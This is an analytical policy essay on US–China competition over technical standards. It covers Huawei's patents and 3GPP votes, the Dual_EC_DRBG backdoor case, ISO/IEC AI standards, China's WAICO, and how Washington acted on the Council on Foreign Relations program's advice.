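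Chinese AI models can spread more easily because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download. Thibaut thinks this makes the rest of the Chinese package more attractive. This may be true, but a ministry can also run an Alibaba model on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre.

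## What is at stake for security and AI governance, and the advice to Washington

In his 2020 testimony, Segal argued that when a country shapes technical standards, its companies can earn royalties and sell more, its government can spread its political preferences, and its intelligence agencies may find it easier to spy.

### Market power

Huawei earns modest royalties from its patents, despite the alarm over 5G. In 2021 the company said it would charge phone makers at most $2.50 for each 5G phone. Its patent licences brought in $560 million in 2022, less than 1 percent of its revenue. Qualcomm's licensing business took in about $6.4 billion in its 2022 financial year, more than eleven times as much.

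These figures understate what Huawei's patents are worth, because companies with many patents often swap licences instead of paying each other. Without its patents, Huawei would pay its rivals much more to sell its phones and base stations. But the head start in selling equipment probably matters more to Huawei than the royalties.

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) explain in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that China can also use an international standard to protect its home market. It could push one of its domestic standards through the ITU, whose safeguards they consider weak, and then require all products sold in China to follow it. Foreign companies would have to redesign their products, and their governments would find it harder to complain because World Trade Organization rules favour regulations based on international standards. This would help Chinese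 companies even if no other country used the standard.

### Political influence

A technical specification can contain political choices. Suppose a standard for police cameras includes a data field for ethnicity. Every compliant system then has a place to record it, and software companies have a reason to offer tools that fill it in.

Most of the program's evidence of Chinese political influence concerns internet control rather than technical standards. *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*, the Council on Foreign Relations' 2022 task force report, states that China had held meetings and seminars on its model of internet control with at least 30 countries. In 2021, Cambodia adopted a gateway that routes all web traffic through a point where the state can monitor it. These examples support the claim that China is spreading cyber sovereignty, its principle that each state may govern the internet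 within its borders as it chooses. But a government can pass a censorship law or build a gateway without any new international standard.

There is better evidence of political pressure on Chinese companies inside the standards bodies. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, faced a backlash at home over an earlier vote. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose methods for correcting transmission errors in 5G. Huawei favoured polar codes, while Qualcomm favoured LDPC, which Lenovo supported at one stage. Huawei got only part of what it wanted, because 3GPP chose LDPC for the channels that carry users' data and polar codes for the control signals. Two years later, Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of betraying its country, and its founder publicly appealed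 for Chinese companies to unite.

### Intelligence and Dual_EC_DRBG

Segal used an American example to show that a spy agency could exploit a standard. Encryption depends on random numbers that an outsider cannot predict. Software usually produces them with a generator, which starts from a secret value, called the "state", and updates it after each output. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, recommended four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, had a weakness that looked like a deliberate back door.

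The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which mathematicians can define addition. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. In each round, the generator does the following:

1. It calculates a secret number, r, from its current state.
2. It multiplies Q by r and outputs most of the digits of the resulting point's x-coordinate.
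3. It multiplies P by r and uses that point's x-coordinate as its next state.

If whoever chose the points made P equal to e times Q and kept the number e, that person can take an output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, and recover the point rQ. Multiplying it by e gives e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, and the x-coordinate of rP is the generator's next state. The attacker can then predict every later output and decrypt messages that rely on the generator.

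In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, described this attack, which needed only about 32 bytes of output. They did not claim that anyone knew e. In 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had written the standard and become its sole editor. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it.

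This case gives Segal some support against defenders of open standards. ISO had also included Dual_EC_DRBG in an international standard, so the weakness got through an international process as well as an American one. Publishing the design let outsiders find the problem, but NIST kept recommending the generator for six years afterward.

Even so, a Chinese agency would find it hard to repeat what the NSA did, because NIST trusted the NSA's expertise and worked closely with it on cryptography. A Chinese cipher would face more suspicion, as ZUC did. 3GPP adopted ZUC in 2011 as an additional option for 4G networks, but only after outside cryptographers had examined it and its designers had fixed a weakness. Nobody has publicly shown that it contains a back door.

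A weak standard can also be exploited only in products that use it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls. In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's value for the constant Q with their own, which could have let them decrypt customers' traffic. The NSA also lost influence. In 2018 ISO rejected two encryption methods the agency had designed, after delegates from several US allies had said they did not trust the agency.

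Chinese spies also have easier methods. The task force describes Chinese rules that require researchers to report software vulnerabilities to the government first, and says the rules appear to have made the state's hackers much more capable. A Council on Foreign Relations publications list shows that Segal wrote in January 2025 about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that broke into US telecoms companies. The hackers did not need a Chinese standard to get in. Segal's intelligence claim is plausible, but no public case shows China planting a weakness in an international standard.

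### What AI standards cover

China's 2017 AI development plan aimed to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, as Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) recounts. Segal noted that the plan includes safety and ethics under standards, as well as interoperability. An engineer who writes an AI standard may therefore also be helping to decide what counts as acceptable AI.

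ISO and the IEC now publish standards of this kind through a joint committee on AI, while the ITU works more on AI in networks and multimedia. Some examples:

| Standard | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-T Y.3172 | 2019 | Using machine learning in telecoms networks |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | Definitions of AI terms |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Managing AI within an organisation |
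| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Assessing effects on people and society |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard that companies are most likely to mention to customers, because an outside auditor can certify that they follow it. A company has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects, and check whether its controls work. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or specify which uses of AI are ethical, so two companies could pass the audit and make very different decisions about facial recognition.

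This limits how far anyone can spread political values through the standard, but definitions and procedures still matter when laws depend on them. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the relevant European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. European committees write those standards and can adopt ISO and IEC texts, so a choice in an international committee could affect what companies must do to sell AI in Europe.

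Nationality does not reliably show who controls the joint committee. The United States holds the committee's secretariat, but the first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post, and the first meeting was in Beijing.

### China's proposals for governing AI

In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance in which it called for faster work on technical standards for security, industrial use and ethics, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). China also proposed common standards for computing power and for the energy and water that AI uses. The Carnegie Endowment saw an accompanying proposal for a world AI organisation as a sign that China wanted to shape the field, although the proposal had few administrative details.

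A year later, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the launch, President Xi Jinping called for countries to align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

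WAICO gives China a place to promote its standards, but engineers and companies elsewhere don't have to use them. Chatham House thinks China's governance proposals would attract little support without its popular AI models. That seems right, and it suggests China's influence over AI rules will depend heavily on whether people keep choosing its products. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) are more worried. They argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of Chinese rules and standards would hurt American companies.

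The program's recent writing has less on standards than Segal's testimony did. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), a CFR collection to which Segal also contributed, lists standards among the things the United States and China are competing over. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* considers the larger question of how superintelligence would change geopolitics if it arrived within three to five years.

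Kat Duffy, the program's senior fellow, dealt with standards more directly in the Council's *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Trump administration wanted to use the US position in standards bodies to promote its AI policy, but Duffy pointed out that it had just fired many of the State Department's technology experts and treated even old allies as markets to capture.

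### Segal's advice in 2020

Segal made six main recommendations to Washington:

- Create a cyber bureau in the State Department, so that one office could lead diplomacy on technology.
- Use development finance to help other countries buy equipment from Huawei's rivals.
- Fund research centres for 5G and 6G.
- Have NIST study China's role in standards, and hold dialogues on the subject.
- Agree common rules with allies.
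- Avoid copying Beijing's top-down model.

Most of this advice is about making American technology and diplomacy more competitive, and little of it would change the standards bodies. The last recommendation matters because Washington's obvious reaction to a state-directed rival is to start directing its own companies. That would weaken a system in which engineers from competing companies can reject a bad proposal, no matter which government supports it.

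### The 2022 task force

The task force began from a much gloomier view of the internet, declaring that "the era of the global internet is over" and that Washington could not reverse the fragmentation. Its main proposal was a coalition of states that trust one another enough to let data flow between them.

Members would have to regulate the internet through transparent, accountable rules, cooperate against cyberattacks and refrain from malicious attacks of their own, but they would not all have to be democracies or have identical privacy laws. The task force wanted digital trade to be the main attraction. It thought access to a market including the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea might persuade India and Brazil to join. Members would also coordinate on international standards.

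None of the report's 16 headline recommendations is mainly about standards. The task force did ask Congress to pass a bill that would invest in US leadership in standards organisations, and it wanted the coalition to support open standards for software. It also repeated two of Segal's earlier ideas, with additions. It called for new funding for digital infrastructure abroad, especially undersea cables, but wanted private companies to lead wherever a project could make money. It also welcomed the State Department's new cyber bureau and asked that all Foreign Service officers spend time on digital issues.

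If the coalition's members responded to Chinese standards by writing standards only among themselves, they could speed up the fragmentation that the task force regretted. The proposal works better as a way for friendly countries to prepare for ISO or ITU meetings that China also attends.

### What Washington did

The State Department opened its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022. Nathaniel Fick, who co-chaired the task force, became its first ambassador later that year. But the bureau opened three months before the report came out, and members of both parties in Congress had wanted one for years, so the timing is no reason to credit the program with its creation.

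In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio moved the bureau from the deputy secretary's office to the department's economic section, according to Nextgov's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). That July the department cut staff, including some who worked on relations with individual countries, according to Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025).

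The department also split the bureau's work among three entities. One is a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which handles dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons in space, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. Christopher Painter, a former US cyber coordinator, told Cybersecurity Dive that foreign governments had liked having "a one-stop shop at State". In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady as the second cyber ambassador, filling a post vacant since early 2025. Matishak (2026) wrote in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that it was unclear how much influence Cassady would have.

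Other policies resembled Segal's advice. In the defence act for 2021, Congress ordered a study of Chinese influence on standards, and NIST commissioned the study and collected comments from industry. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $1.5 billion for open wireless technology and set up a pilot programme to help smaller organisations attend standards meetings. Sheehan and Feldgoise noted six months later that the pilot still had no funding. The commission that had heard Segal's testimony took up a separate idea, an interagency committee on technical standards, according to ASME's *U.S.-China Commission Releases 2020 Annual Report to Congress*.

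In May 2023 the Biden administration published a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technology. The administration promised more research funding, broader participation, training for standards experts and support for fair procedures, and left the private sector in the lead. This fits Segal's advice not to imitate Beijing, but industry had already led American standards work for decades.

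The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more combative. In a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute (2026), it called on the government to get other countries to adopt American AI, hardware and standards. It also proposed a programme to export complete packages of American chips, software and training, with financing. In the CFR collection on the plan, Jonathan Hillman, from another CFR program, called the export programme promising because offering a full package had helped Huawei win customers. Michael Horowitz, also from outside the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, warned that countering Chinese influence at the ITU would require staff and money, which the administration's other policies were cutting.

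By 2026 Washington was pressing countries to choose a side. A State Department draft letter warned 35 governments that joining China's AI framework would exclude them from the US-led coalition, according to ChinaTechNews' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. The 2022 task force had also wanted a coalition, but one that would attract undecided countries. It had criticised an earlier US-led declaration on the internet as too exclusive, and the draft letter went much further in excluding countries.

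In September 2026, OpenAI also urged the US government to work with other countries on technical standards for the most advanced AI, including systems that help build their successors (ChinaTechNews, *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, 2026).

### The risk of overreacting

Sheehan and Feldgoise think Washington could do more damage to the standards system than China is doing. A company that wants to manipulate a standard has to get it past competitors who know the subject, then persuade the industry to use it. Many companies ignore weak ITU standards. ISO published several options when its members could not agree on a shipping container standard, and left the choice to the market.

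The comments that NIST collected support this view. Sheehan and Feldgoise read submissions from 15 private-sector organisations in the United States, most of them industry associations. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise admit that some organisations may have kept quiet because they feared retaliation by China or an excessive response from Washington.

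Researchers at CSET add that 5G is a misleading example. Huawei and ZTE had a technical lead that Chinese companies lack in most fields, and phones and networks have to work together. In many other industries, a company can reject a standard it dislikes and still sell its products.

US export controls have already backfired in standards work. After Washington restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019, some American companies stopped taking part in standards discussions that Huawei attended, because they feared that sharing technical information would break the law. Huawei then faced fewer American competitors in those discussions. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules for standards work in 2020 and again in 2022. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) similarly defends the open system as a source of American strength.

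Segal's best reply is that the exceptions matter most for security. Sheehan and Feldgoise themselves want Washington to prioritize 5G, where switching standards would be difficult, and the ITU, where manipulation is easier. AI could become another exception if more governments write standards into law.

Dual_EC_DRBG also shows a gap in the survey evidence. If NIST had asked companies in 2006 whether anyone was manipulating its cryptography standards, most would probably have said no. The case calls for more independent experts to check the technical details, but Sheehan and Feldgoise cite an estimate that sending one engineer to standards meetings can cost a company more than $300,000 a year. They want the government to help smaller companies and civil society groups pay.
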